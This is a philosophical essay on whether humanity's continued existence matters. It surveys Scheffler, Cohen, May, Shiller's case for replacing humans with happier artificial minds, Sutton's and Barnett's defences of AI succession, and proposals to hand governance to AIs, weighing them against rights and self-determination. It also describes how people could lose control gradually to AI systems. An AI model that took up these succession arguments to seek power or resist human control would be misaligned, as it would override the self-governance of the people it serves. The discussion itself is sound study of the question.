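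Scheffler's evidence for the conjecture is a novel and his own sense of how people would feel. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought that people would go on caring about whatever they valued for its own sake. Scheffler makes exceptions for relief from severe pain and, with some hesitation, for friendship. His conjecture is convincing about cancer research but less so about music, since a cellist might play her quartets with more feeling than ever because nobody would play them after her. Scheffler also admits that people who lost confidence in their activities might be making a mistake. He has good grounds for saying that people value the survival of humanity, but they could all be wrong to value it.

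### Keeping what we have

One reason to think they aren't wrong comes from Cohen (2011). In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, based mainly on two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond counting how much value it contains. Someone who values a thing *particularly* values it as the thing it is. An admirer of a medieval church may not want to knock it down for a slightly finer one, even if she has never been inside. Someone who values a thing *personally* values it because of her own relation to it. A woman may keep her grandmother's chipped teapot when a shop sells better ones, though strangers would have no such reason to keep it. Cohen more briefly defends a third idea, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

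Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that this bias towards existing things isn't absolute. If the new church would be far better, or if people would die because the old one was kept, the admirer may have to give it up. But she will sometimes end up with less value than she could have had. Cohen acknowledges that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value" (quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, 2008).

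The blogger replies that we are all biased towards the people we love, and wouldn't swap them for strangers we would get on with even better. He thinks this bias is fortunate but perhaps not strictly rational, and that Cohen turns it into a principle that applies without any personal connection. Cohen could answer that someone who would trade her friend for a slightly wittier one misunderstands what a friend is, rather than reasoning better than the rest of us. It is harder to say the same of someone who would trade a church for a slightly better one.

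Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, offers another way to explain many of Cohen's examples. If the old church is valuable partly because of its history, the new one may not be better, and even someone who wants as much value as possible can keep the old one. Both explanations will often give us reason to keep humanity, since nothing new could have our history. But if a replacement were good enough to make up for the lost history, only Cohen's explanation would still give us some reason to refuse it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with basing such a reason on the mere fact that a thing exists, or on people's attitudes to it. He prefers to base it on how our choices affect the thing itself.

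If humanity has particular value, even a Martian has some reason to want it to continue. If its value is personal, only those who stand in the right relation to humanity have this reason, so this view is similar in form to indexical speciesism. A person can hold both views, just as a great painter's grandchild might love one of his paintings both for what it is and because their grandfather painted it.

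The University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015) describes Scheffler's argument that a disposition to conserve strongly supports concern for our successors. The apparent paradox is that future people don't exist yet, so we can't conserve them, and Cohen's bias might seem not to apply to them. But humanity exists now, and like a choir or a university, it can last only by taking in new members.

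### Languages, crafts, friendships and inquiries

Someone who wants humanity to continue usually cares about more than the species. A language can lose its last speaker without anyone being worse off, since her grandchildren may get along well in Spanish. But nobody will ever again get certain jokes, or hear why one line of a poem is better than another. Someone who regrets this values that particular language, and wouldn't be consoled by a newly invented one with a larger vocabulary. The grandchildren may also value it personally, because it was their grandmother's. A dictionary and recordings would preserve much information about the language, but keeping it in use requires people who speak it to each other.

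Crafts depend even more obviously on people who come later. Scheffler describes traditions as practices people set up to preserve what they value beyond any one lifetime. A violin maker who takes on apprentices preserves a way of working that she didn't invent and won't complete. In an infertile world she could still make violins, but she would have nobody to teach. If a factory could make violins that sounded slightly better, an orchestra might reasonably buy them, but Cohen would still see a reason to keep some workshops open.

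A particular friendship, by contrast, ends when the friends die, and nobody else can carry it on for them. The practice of friendship, in which people choose each other, share jokes, quarrel and forgive, can last, but it doesn't seem to need posterity to give it a point. Scheffler thinks friendship might matter even more in an infertile world, though friends also need outside interests to talk about, and many of those would fade. Frick's view fits friendship better than Scheffler's. We can think it good that there are friends in the world, and want there to be friends in a thousand years, without thinking our own friendships would be pointless otherwise.

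Unfinished inquiries give a different reason for humanity to continue. Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that an early end to humanity would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone. Parfit thought ethics was one example. He argued that belief in God had held back the free development of moral reasoning for most of history, so non-religious ethics was still very young and we couldn't yet know how far it might go. Centuries of work on how life began would also be left unfinished if humanity ended early. This reason would no longer apply if we completed these inquiries. It is also less tied to human beings than the other reasons, since an answer is just as true if somebody else finds it. Anyone who still cares who finds the answer must want *us* to understand it, and not just want it to be found.

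This doesn't justify preserving everything humans do. Cockfighting is an old tradition with skilled practitioners, but Cohen wants to conserve things that have value, and a practice isn't valuable just because it is old. Valuable things could also be lost even if humanity survives, because languages and crafts die out while the population grows. For someone who cares mainly about these goods, human survival is therefore not enough, and it might not be necessary if non-human successors could carry them on.

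### If humanity must end, why does it matter when?

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it makes no difference whether this happens sooner or later. He allows that each generation has its own reasons to prefer a later end, since people want successors who will remember them and take an interest in their work, but other considerations can outweigh these reasons.

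One reply to the claim that humanity will end eventually anyway is that every person dies eventually too, and this doesn't make murder harmless. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* makes a similar point against people who welcome extinction. But a murder victim loses years she would have enjoyed, whereas a species enjoys nothing. The despair of Scheffler's last generation doesn't settle the matter either, because some generation has to be the last, and it will presumably despair whenever it lives.

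A better reply is that people can have reason to preserve something they value without showing that the world contains more value the longer that thing lasts. A museum guard who sees a fire near a Rembrandt has a reason to put it out, and it would be strange for him to hesitate because the canvas will rot one day anyway. The painting doesn't become more beautiful by surviving another century. His reason comes from what the painting is and from his being able to save it. People alive now have the same kind of reason to preserve humanity.

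Lenman can say that this reason belongs to the guard and isn't an impersonal fact about which history of the world is best. He may be right, but then we don't need the impersonal fact. Knutzen's point about unfinished business also gives us some impersonal reason to care when humanity ends. If humanity had died out in 1750, it would never have abolished slavery or discovered how species evolve, and a history that ends there seems worse than one that continues.

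Lenman's argument is stronger against anyone who thinks humanity should last as long as possible. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will break apart some day. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have a point if the end were near. As things are, he suggests, we need only a healthy and indefinitely long future for humanity, and billions of years mean nothing to us. Toby Handfield goes further, arguing that the main reasons to prolong the species are the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending it, and thinks our descendants may have to choose between those reasons and their own attachments and projects.

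### Who would have a complaint?

Suppose everybody freely decided to have no more children, and the last people lived out their lives in comfort. Finneron-Burns asks who would have been wronged. She applies contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, and neither can "civilisation", since it isn't a person. On her view, causing extinction is wrong only because of what it does to existing people, such as killing them early or causing them pain and distress.

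Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that ending humanity would wrong the dead, because many of our forebears gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This is plausible if we end humanity the year after they die. But a woman who died fighting smallpox has already helped a great many people, and it is hard to believe that every later generation owes it to her to have children.

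It seems better to accept that the end of humanity would wrong nobody, but deny that this settles whether it would be bad. If the last man on Earth spent his final afternoon burning everything in the Louvre, nobody would have a complaint against him, but most of us would still think he had done something terrible. Scanlon meant his theory to cover what people owe to each other, which leaves room for other reasons. Finneron-Burns's argument still limits what we may do to prevent extinction. If too few people wanted children, a government that forced them to have some would be wronging them to prevent an outcome that would give nobody a complaint.

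### What humans do to animals

Todd May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, accepts that much would be lost. In a passage from his later book *Should We Go Extinct?*, quoted on the blog Delight Springs (2026), he says the loss would be tragic partly because art and science would disappear, and partly because we would have brought it on ourselves, like Oedipus or King Lear. But he thinks extinction might still be a good thing, because humans damage ecosystems by changing the climate, crowd into habitats that would otherwise be intact, and breed vast numbers of animals that live in misery in factory farms.

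May questions whether human culture makes up for the suffering we cause animals. He asks how many people we would be willing to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and expects the number to be very small or zero. He then asks how much animal suffering we would accept for the sake of our arts and sciences. Unless animals matter far less than we do, he thinks, any reasonable answer would be far less than the suffering we actually cause. He doesn't conclude that people now alive should kill themselves, since they have much to lose and future people don't yet exist. He is also not certain of his conclusion, which he calls a live possibility that disturbs him.

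Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replies that we could stop destroying the world. This is plausible, since factory farming is only a few generations old and human beings lived without it for nearly all of their history. If the trouble is what we do, we should change that before we consider getting rid of ourselves. May's *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race* compares humanity to a child whose parents somehow know beforehand that it will do irreparable harm. But nobody knows this about humanity, and we, unlike the parents, can still influence how it turns out.

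The reply depends on whether people will change, and so far they have mostly bred more animals. Wild animals would also go on suffering without us, and only creatures like us could ever try to relieve that suffering. May could still be right about the balance of good and harm. If he is, humanity still has final value, which is why its end would be a tragedy. Anyone who thinks humanity should continue then has to say that this value, together with the good in human lives, is worth the harm they expect.

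### One species among others

People who give money to save the white-headed duck, or who would mourn the last blue whale, usually value those species for their own sake. Wanting humanity to continue for the same sort of reason doesn't make such a person a speciesist.

She may still care more about humanity than about ducks. If this is because humans write poems and argue about justice, then she thinks humanity has more in it to value, and a Martian could agree. If it is because humanity is *her* species, she values it personally, as people often love their native language most without thinking it better than others. Neither reason commits her to discounting a duck's pain.

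Someone can value other groups and still be prejudiced. Some racists say they wish every race well and only want their own to last. But that would require people to choose husbands and wives by ancestry, which would harm living people. And apart from a culture, which anyone can learn, it is hard to see what they would be preserving. A similar question arises for someone who values humanity only for its DNA, but not for Frick or for someone who wants to keep a language or a craft.

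The harm we would accept to preserve a species matters as well. Conservationists cull ruddy ducks to protect a rare species, but hardly anyone would cull human beings for that purpose. Most of us think a person has more to lose than a duck, which may justify the difference. It wouldn't justify painful experiments on pigs to save humanity if we would refuse to do the same to humans with similar minds who would suffer no more than the pigs. Anyone who would experiment on the pigs but not on those humans is a speciesist because she treats them differently, not because she wants humanity to survive.

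## Does impartial ethics favour replacing humanity with better-off successors?

Someone who values humanity only as a carrier of happiness seems to have a reason to want it to make way for any beings who would be happier. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, drew this conclusion in 2017. He argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours and take fewer resources to sustain, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

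1. Welfare matters equally, whoever has it.
2. We will be able to create artificial minds with much better lives than human beings could have on the same resources.
3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at little cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. So we should let artificial minds take humanity's place.

### From better lives to replacement

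Shiller assumes the premise about artificial minds, including that they can be conscious. He expects that they could fall in love, write novels and see the beauty of a mathematical proof. Humans evolved to survive rather than to be happy, so we grow old and sick, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to each other. Designers could create artificial minds without these flaws.

Shiller spends more time on the premise about future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for a small economic gain if this left later generations much worse off. But a different climate policy would also change who meets and has children with whom. The people who suffer from the heat would otherwise never have lived, so heating the planet hasn't made them worse off. Shiller concludes that it is wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with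 more. People who keep the world human when artificial minds would live much better are making the same kind of choice. One could object that we have a stronger duty not to harm people than to help them. But harming someone normally means making that person worse off, and neither choice makes anyone worse off than they would have been.

Singer's principle of equal consideration does not by itself favour replacing humanity. It tells us how to weigh the interests of beings who have them, and beings who will never exist have none. A farmer who gives a pig's pleasure the same weight as a human's has no duty to breed happier pigs. But Narveson's view that making happy people is morally neutral does not fully rule out replacement. Someone can think we have no reason to create future beings and still think that, if we do create some, we should choose those who would have the better lives.

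Shiller compares this to a choice that parents face. Savulescu has argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller sees no reason to apply this only to biological children. But suppose a couple could have a healthy child of their own or, by using a donated embryo, a child who would probably be a little healthier and happier. Few people think they ought to use the embryo. Shiller can accept this, because he claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing for our species to do, not that anyone would do wrong by having human children.

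He also rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end because people stopped having children, or had fewer in each generation. He thinks the last humans needn't despair, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after us. This might comfort the last generation in Scheffler's infertile world. But although Danaher's argument gives us a reason to create artificial offspring, it doesn't give us a reason to disappear.

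Some readers will object that a perfect life would be shallow. Shiller agrees that a good life may need obstacles, but thinks it very unlikely that humans already have the ideal amount of illness and bad luck. Others would prefer to improve humans rather than replace them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. Still others would miss humanity as part of the world's diversity. He replies that designed minds could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a few small communities of humans anyway.

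In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals too, since wild animals suffer so much. So he isn't singling humans out. By the same reasoning, the successors would have to be replaced as soon as somebody could design minds with still better lives. Anyone who shares Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things will object to every replacement, including those that come after humanity has gone.

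### Does it matter what comes next?

Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, defends succession on different grounds. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

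Sutton then asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Humans can create other intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how their children's minds work, whereas designed minds would understand themselves well enough to design others. He thinks we should be proud to have started this. In a talk summary, *The future of AI*, he says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

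Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it. Everyone will die, but doctors still treat disease rather than welcome it. Succession could be a disaster even if nobody can prevent it, though resisting it would then be futile. If people can prevent or delay it, they need some reason not to. Being a stage in the development of the universe isn't such a reason, because the same is true of the Sun eventually swelling and scorching the Earth.

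The phrase "the point of view of the universe" comes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who meant that one person's good matters no more than another's. On his view, successors would have a claim on the future only if their lives went well. Sutton's four stages, by contrast, don't depend on whether the designed beings feel anything. Williams, who thought the universe had no point of view, would have rejected both Sidgwick's position and Sutton's.

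Some of Sutton's arguments don't depend on cosmic history. He thinks humanity's record is poor, and that having been here first shouldn't make us feel entitled to have things our way. He also warns that people who insist on their own plan for the whole future will end up fighting people with other plans. Patel replied that dissatisfaction with the present isn't a reason to accept just any change, and gave the Bolshevik Revolution as an example. He added that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though they would be human. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. But it is hard to see how an inevitable change could be voluntary for people who don't want it.

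Dan Faggella, who hosts a series of interviews about what should follow humanity, supports succession only on certain conditions. In *A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life*, he describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", and he calls such an intelligence a worthy successor. The title of his interview with the British astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, states one possible condition. Because Faggella requires a successor to be worthy, and not just the next to arrive, his view is closer to Shiller's than to Sutton's. It also gives its supporters a reason to oppose unworthy successors.

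Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) is about supporters of succession. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protesting that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Samuel thinks we need a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. Someone who wants humans to flourish may be a speciesist, or may just doubt that the successors would flourish.

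### The asteroid and the takeover

Matthew Barnett argues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, that the usual reason for delaying AI is less impartial than its supporters think, but he doesn't argue that we should replace humanity.

That reason starts from the size of the future. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of losing everything by one in a million. The same reasoning applies to an asteroid, which would kill everyone and leave nobody to build anything afterwards. But Barnett points out that AIs who took over from humans might build a civilisation across many galaxies. In that case most of the future wouldn't be lost, although humans would no longer control it. He thinks people who treat the takeover as being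 as bad as the asteroid must be assuming that the human species matters for its own sake, and he calls this assumption speciesist.

Barnett explains in two other posts why he takes an AI civilisation seriously. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he says that future AIs will quite likely have interests that matter morally, and that we shouldn't discriminate against them for being made of silicon or for having come from training rather than natural selection. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that even AIs who don't share our goals could be conscious and would have learned from human data, so he thinks they would matter about as much as humans do.

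Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. But he says anyone mainly worried about living people should also count those who would die during a delay, before AI could find cures for their diseases. He thinks someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 percent has good personal reasons to want AI sooner, while someone who puts it above 50 percent may reasonably want a delay.

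Whether this is right depends on how much safer a delay would make us. Suppose AI built now would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would halve that risk. Without the delay, a young woman and her grandmother would each have a 90 percent chance of living to enjoy the benefits. If the young woman has a 3 percent chance of dying during those ten years, waiting would raise her chance to about 92 percent (0.97 × 0.95). If her grandmother has a 70 percent chance of dying in that time, waiting would lower hers to less than 29 percent (0.30 × 0.95). The delay would be in the young woman's interest but against her grandmother's, even if they agreed about the risk.

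Barnett is right that the asteroid and the takeover are different, and that people who compare them should say what they think the AIs would do afterwards. But his opponents needn't discount anyone's interests. Someone might value humanity's existence for its own sake, as Frick does, while giving a machine's pain the same weight as her own. Or she might expect an AI civilisation to contain little of value. Barnett accepts that this expectation could support an impartial case for delay, though he thinks people seldom make that case in any detail.

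### Successors who feel nothing or want the wrong things

If the successors aren't conscious, most impartial theories imply that replacing humanity would be as bad as the asteroid. Even if machines covered a thousand planets with factories and libraries, nobody would enjoy any of it. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious mind. He warns critics not to depend on this doubt, because a better understanding of the mind might remove it. They would then have to say whether they would accept replacement by beings who certainly were conscious.

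We can't find out whether a machine has feelings just by asking it, since a system trained on human writing could talk convincingly about its feelings whether or not it had any. But we shouldn't assume that machines feel nothing. If some of them can feel, their numbers could be enormous. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, raise the possibility that the interests of near-future AI systems might outweigh human interests, at least when added together. That would be a reason to treat such systems well, and would make creating ones with miserable lives far worse.

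Consciousness isn't enough either, because a conscious machine might care only about proving theorems and use the resources of a galaxy to build computers that felt nothing. Barnett replies that we know little about what future AIs will want, so they could just as easily create more value than humans as less. But we know that human societies contain a good deal of happiness along with their misery, and we know nothing comparable about a civilisation of AIs. If AIs competed for power, the winners wouldn't necessarily be the happiest or the kindest.

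The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, thinks that a civilisation's values could make an even greater difference. He guesses that a future which follows a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future in which nobody aims at what is best would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If these guesses are anywhere near right, an impartial person should care much more about which successors we get than about whether we get any.

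Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to do badly by this standard and wants wise, well-meaning AIs to make most of the important decisions. But the AIs would first have to pass tests of their motives, their grasp of philosophy and their judgment in less important matters. Giving control to AIs with the wrong values would be "extremely bad". The proposal doesn't require human extinction, since humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

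### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a human future is worth 100 units of welfare. The successors have a 0.5 chance of being conscious, and if they aren't, their future is worth nothing. If they are conscious, how good their future would be depends on how well they live:

- If it would be worth 100, replacement has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Impartial reasoning favours humans, by 100 to 50.
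- If it would be worth 300, replacement has an expected value of 0.5 × 300 = 150. Impartial reasoning favours the successors, by 150 to 100.

If the successors' future would be no better than ours, any doubt about whether they are conscious favours humans. If it would be three times as good, expected value favours the successors as long as the chance that they are conscious is greater than one in three. Doubt about their aims also lowers the expected value of their future. If our future is worth 100 and theirs could be worth 300, a 50 percent chance that they are conscious gives theirs an expected value of 150. But if conscious successors had only a 40 percent chance of wanting anything worthwhile, and would otherwise create nothing of value, that would fall to 0.5 × 0.4 × 300 = 60, which is less than the value of our own future.

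To reverse the result of 150 against 100, we would have to give the human future a bonus of more than 50. We could multiply human welfare by more than 1.5, as an absolute speciesist does, or add more than 50 for the final value of humanity's existence. The speciesist would also have to give a painkiller to a man with seven units of pain before a conscious machine with ten, because 7 × 1.5 is 10.5. Someone who instead adds value for humanity's existence can still give the painkiller to the machine, because she hasn't discounted its pain.

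If the successors' future would be worth 3,000, replacement would have an expected value of 1,500, and humanity would need a bonus of more than 1,400 to outweigh that. Few people who care about humanity's survival have any idea whether they value it that much.

But humans and their successors may be able to share resources. Suppose humans kept one percent and the successors had the rest, and that each side's welfare rose in proportion to its share. In the case where a conscious successor civilisation would be worth 300, the humans would produce 1 unit and the successors an expected 148.5. The total of 149.5 is only half a unit less than complete replacement would produce, so anyone who thinks that humanity's existence is worth more than half a unit should prefer to share. Shiller's suggestion of small human communities would sacrifice little welfare for the same reason. Sharing won't satisfy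 people who want humans to stay in charge, and it is safe only if the successors keep to the arrangement.

If we could find out before deciding whether the successors were conscious, we would replace humanity only if they were. In the better case, this plan would have an expected value of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200, compared with 150 for replacing humanity straight away. So even someone with no preference for humans should wait, unless waiting would lose more than 50 units of value. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, asks for mercy on related grounds. Someone may still discover new reasons to keep advanced biological life, and those reasons would come too late if humanity were already extinct.

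### The rights of living people

A utilitarian would count the deaths of living people as a harm in this calculation. Suppose that replacing humanity meant killing everyone alive, and that this did 20 units of harm. Replacement would then be worth 130 in the better case instead of 150. That is still more than 100, so a utilitarian who trusted the numbers would have to accept replacement.

Someone who believes people have a right not to be killed would refuse, for the same reason she wouldn't let a surgeon kill one patient to save five. She thinks the right limits what anyone may do to bring about the better future. Increasing that future's value from 150 to 1,500 wouldn't change her answer, unless she thinks rights give way when enough is at stake. She can say this without preferring humans, as in the case of Williams's aliens.

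Shiller's plan respects this right because nobody kills anyone. But it also wouldn't stop people from having children, so it might not end humanity. Among eight billion people, some will want children even if philosophers advise against it, and those children may want children of their own. If even one community of a few thousand carried on, humanity might survive indefinitely. People who don't yet exist have no right to be born, but respecting each generation's rights could be enough to keep the species going, provided nobody took away what people needed to live.

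People could also lose control of their world without anyone attacking them. Dean Ball describes how this might happen in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate and manufacture better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to hand over control. When enough companies do this, the economy may end up serving machines as much as people, or more. This resembles Sutton's prediction that power goes to the most intelligent, but Ball doesn't think we should welcome it.

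Bentham's Bulldog would let AIs gain control through politics. If digital minds could vote, they would eventually outnumber human voters and make nearly all the decisions, just as each generation of humans gradually takes over from the last. On this view, it may not matter who makes the decisions as long as they are good.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. In a statement quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions than democracy. He thinks that even if this is true, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, and that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also written that we shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race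 Grow*. If people have a right to govern themselves, the fact that wiser beings would govern them better doesn't justify taking that right away.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that if conscious digital minds existed in vast numbers, refusing them the vote would disenfranchise far more beings than handing over power would. An appeal to self-determination doesn't answer this, because the digital minds could make the same appeal. And if we think they would be wrong to kill us to take control, we couldn't switch them off to keep it. But minds that don't yet exist have no right to vote or to be created, so not creating them is much easier to justify than ruling over them once they exist.

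## May people want the future to stay human without proving that it would be better?

Declining to create a mind doesn't wrong it, so people who would rather leave the future to humans than to machines don't yet owe any machine an explanation. Successionists still ask what could justify preferring humans if the machines would be happier and wiser than we are. Nina Panickssery's *why i am not a successionist* answers that this preference doesn't need that kind of justification.

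### Smarter, kinder, happier people

Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to defend a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans". She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. If humanity were certain to die out, she could understand being glad that AIs would carry on, but she objects to choosing extinction when we could avoid it.

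Her family example is partly about violence, and anyone who believes in rights would also refuse to sterilise or kill strangers. To test the preference by itself, suppose a woman has no children and her only nephew has decided to have none. Kind, clever strangers will inherit the family farm, and she agrees that they will be happier there than her family ever was. She can still be sorry, and if she asked her nephew to reconsider, few people would say she first had to prove that his children would be better than the strangers.

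It can be reasonable to want something even if one can't show that it would make the world better from everyone's point of view. Panickssery tells one reader that it would be weird to say he should prefer her family to his own. But she expects them both to want the right to prefer their own families, and to want their species to exist. Her view resembles indexical speciesism, except that it is about who should exist in the future rather than whose interests count for more.

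She also says that biology gave her this preference, which doesn't help her case. One reader replied that biology gave him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. Another answered that this urge gets in the way of people's other aims, whereas some evolved preferences don't. That is a better defence, but it depends on what else a person cares about. The first reader also wants more joy and more kinds of mind in the world, and he might get neither if humans kept the future to themselves.

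The same reasoning might protect a whole line of descent. A farmer doesn't have to give up her land because a neighbour proves that he would get a bigger harvest from it. Perhaps people may likewise keep their place in the world and pass it on to their descendants, even if somebody proves that other beings would use it better. But then everyone must have the same permission. If wanting something were enough, the staff of an AI company who badly wanted to build humanity's successors could do so, and successors who wanted the whole galaxy could take it. The farmer may stay because the land is hers and she takes nothing from her neighbour by staying. Her case therefore supports people who want to keep what they have, and counts against a company that gambles with what belongs to others. It offers less support for keeping the future human if people sell their farms to machines one by one for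 a good price. Anyone who disliked that outcome would have to persuade others not to sell, or to vote for laws against such sales.

Another of Panickssery's readers thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who asks him to sacrifice his children's future for an abstract greater good. This is a good reason to wait, since nobody can undo extinction. But better evidence could one day meet that burden, and Panickssery would still want a human future even then.

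### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, doubts that anyone could prove that a human future would be better. When successionists say that AIs may be more valuable than we are, she asks to whom they would be more valuable. Like Williams, she thinks that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us.

But Samuel doesn't want to keep humanity as it is. She criticises Leo XIV for accepting technology that cures disease while rejecting technology that would augment the species, because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet and with it the shape of our jaws. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view, which ties humanity to fixed traits, the "naive version of humanism". Samuel and Vallor favour a humanism in which we consider, from a human standpoint, what we want to become. It doesn't rank humans above other minds, and Martians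 could decide their own future from a Martian standpoint.

The difficulty is that humans disagree. In September 2025 Samuel attended a symposium in New York on creating a worthy successor. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. He was speaking from a human standpoint too. Samuel thinks the average person would find such views repugnant, which is a good reason not to let a few dozen enthusiasts decide for everyone. But the majority might change its mind. One of Panickssery's readers suggests that most people might eventually regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. A humanism that left the decision to the majority would then not protect Panickssery.

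### "North American values"

Barnett tests arguments that the future should follow human values by replacing "human values" with "North American values." Someone who said that control of the world must never pass to people who didn't share North American values would sound like a chauvinist, and Barnett thinks "human" is just as arbitrary a category. He also asks whose values we mean, since everyone now alive will die and later generations will care about other things. Living people's values will therefore be lost with or without machines. He compares people who care about the species over and above its members to nationalists who put the nation's survival above the welfare of its people.

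This is a serious objection to Panickssery, because a nationalist could copy everything she says about preferring her own kind. One reply is that succession threatens everyone alive, whereas the North American would be excluding people who already exist. Brazilians and Nigerians would have to live in the world he controlled, and they could complain. Apart from animals, humanity has no such outsiders, because the machines it would exclude don't exist yet.

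But a preference about who comes into existence can be objectionable even if the people it excludes never exist. Suppose all the parents in a country selected embryos so that no child would have dark skin. Although the excluded children would never exist to complain, dark-skinned people already living there could, because their neighbours would be showing that they wanted no more people like them. As far as we know, no conscious machine is in that position today. If conscious machines come to live among us, a campaign to prevent any more of them could seem objectionable for the same reason.

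A violent takeover would threaten everyone alive, but some other forms of succession would not. If people had fewer children over three centuries, everyone now living could keep all they have. Those who wanted a human future would then be expressing a wish about strangers who haven't been born, which is closer to the position of Barnett's nationalist.

Another reply is that defending yourself is different from dominating others. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, but he bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to win. He also thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

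Barnett's test also gives a different result when the group is weak. A Sámi reindeer herder who hopes that her great-grandchildren will live by Sámi values doesn't sound like a chauvinist. The same hope for "North American values" sounds worse because we imagine a powerful group imposing its ways on everyone else. We would be like the Sámi if AIs could overpower us, but we are more like the North Americans while we own the AIs and can switch them off. The same wish for a human future could therefore begin as self-defence and turn into domination as the balance of power changed.

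Alexander derives our right to fight the fleet from the basic rights to life, liberty and property. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in his essays *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He thinks we should be wary of treating AIs as enemies just because their values differ from ours, and that an AI which killed people and took their property would be objectionable for doing so. As with Williams's aliens, an appeal to rights isn't chauvinist, but it doesn't support a preference for humans either. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force, whereas Panickssery would object even to a peaceful replacement.

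She could accept Barnett's comparison. A family in Toronto may raise its children to love hockey, hope the city will still be there in five hundred years, and vote to fund the city's libraries. None of this is chauvinism, but it would be if the family thought that everyone else should live the same way or that other people's interests counted for less.

Barnett has also tried to show that people don't care very much about the species. He describes two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the good century. They probably would, but that choice would show only that they don't value the survival of humanity above everything else. A fairer test would give everyone the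 good century in both futures and vary only who comes next.

### Machines that already exist

Preferring a human future wouldn't entitle anyone to torment or delete conscious machines, just as loving his daughter doesn't entitle a father to take another child's kidney for her. One of Panickssery's readers disagrees. He bases ethics on evolution and concludes that only living things that evolved matter morally, so a world containing only AIs would be worth nothing. If he were right, we could do what we liked to conscious machines, unless treating them well benefited us. But it is hard to see why suffering should matter less because natural selection didn't produce the sufferer.

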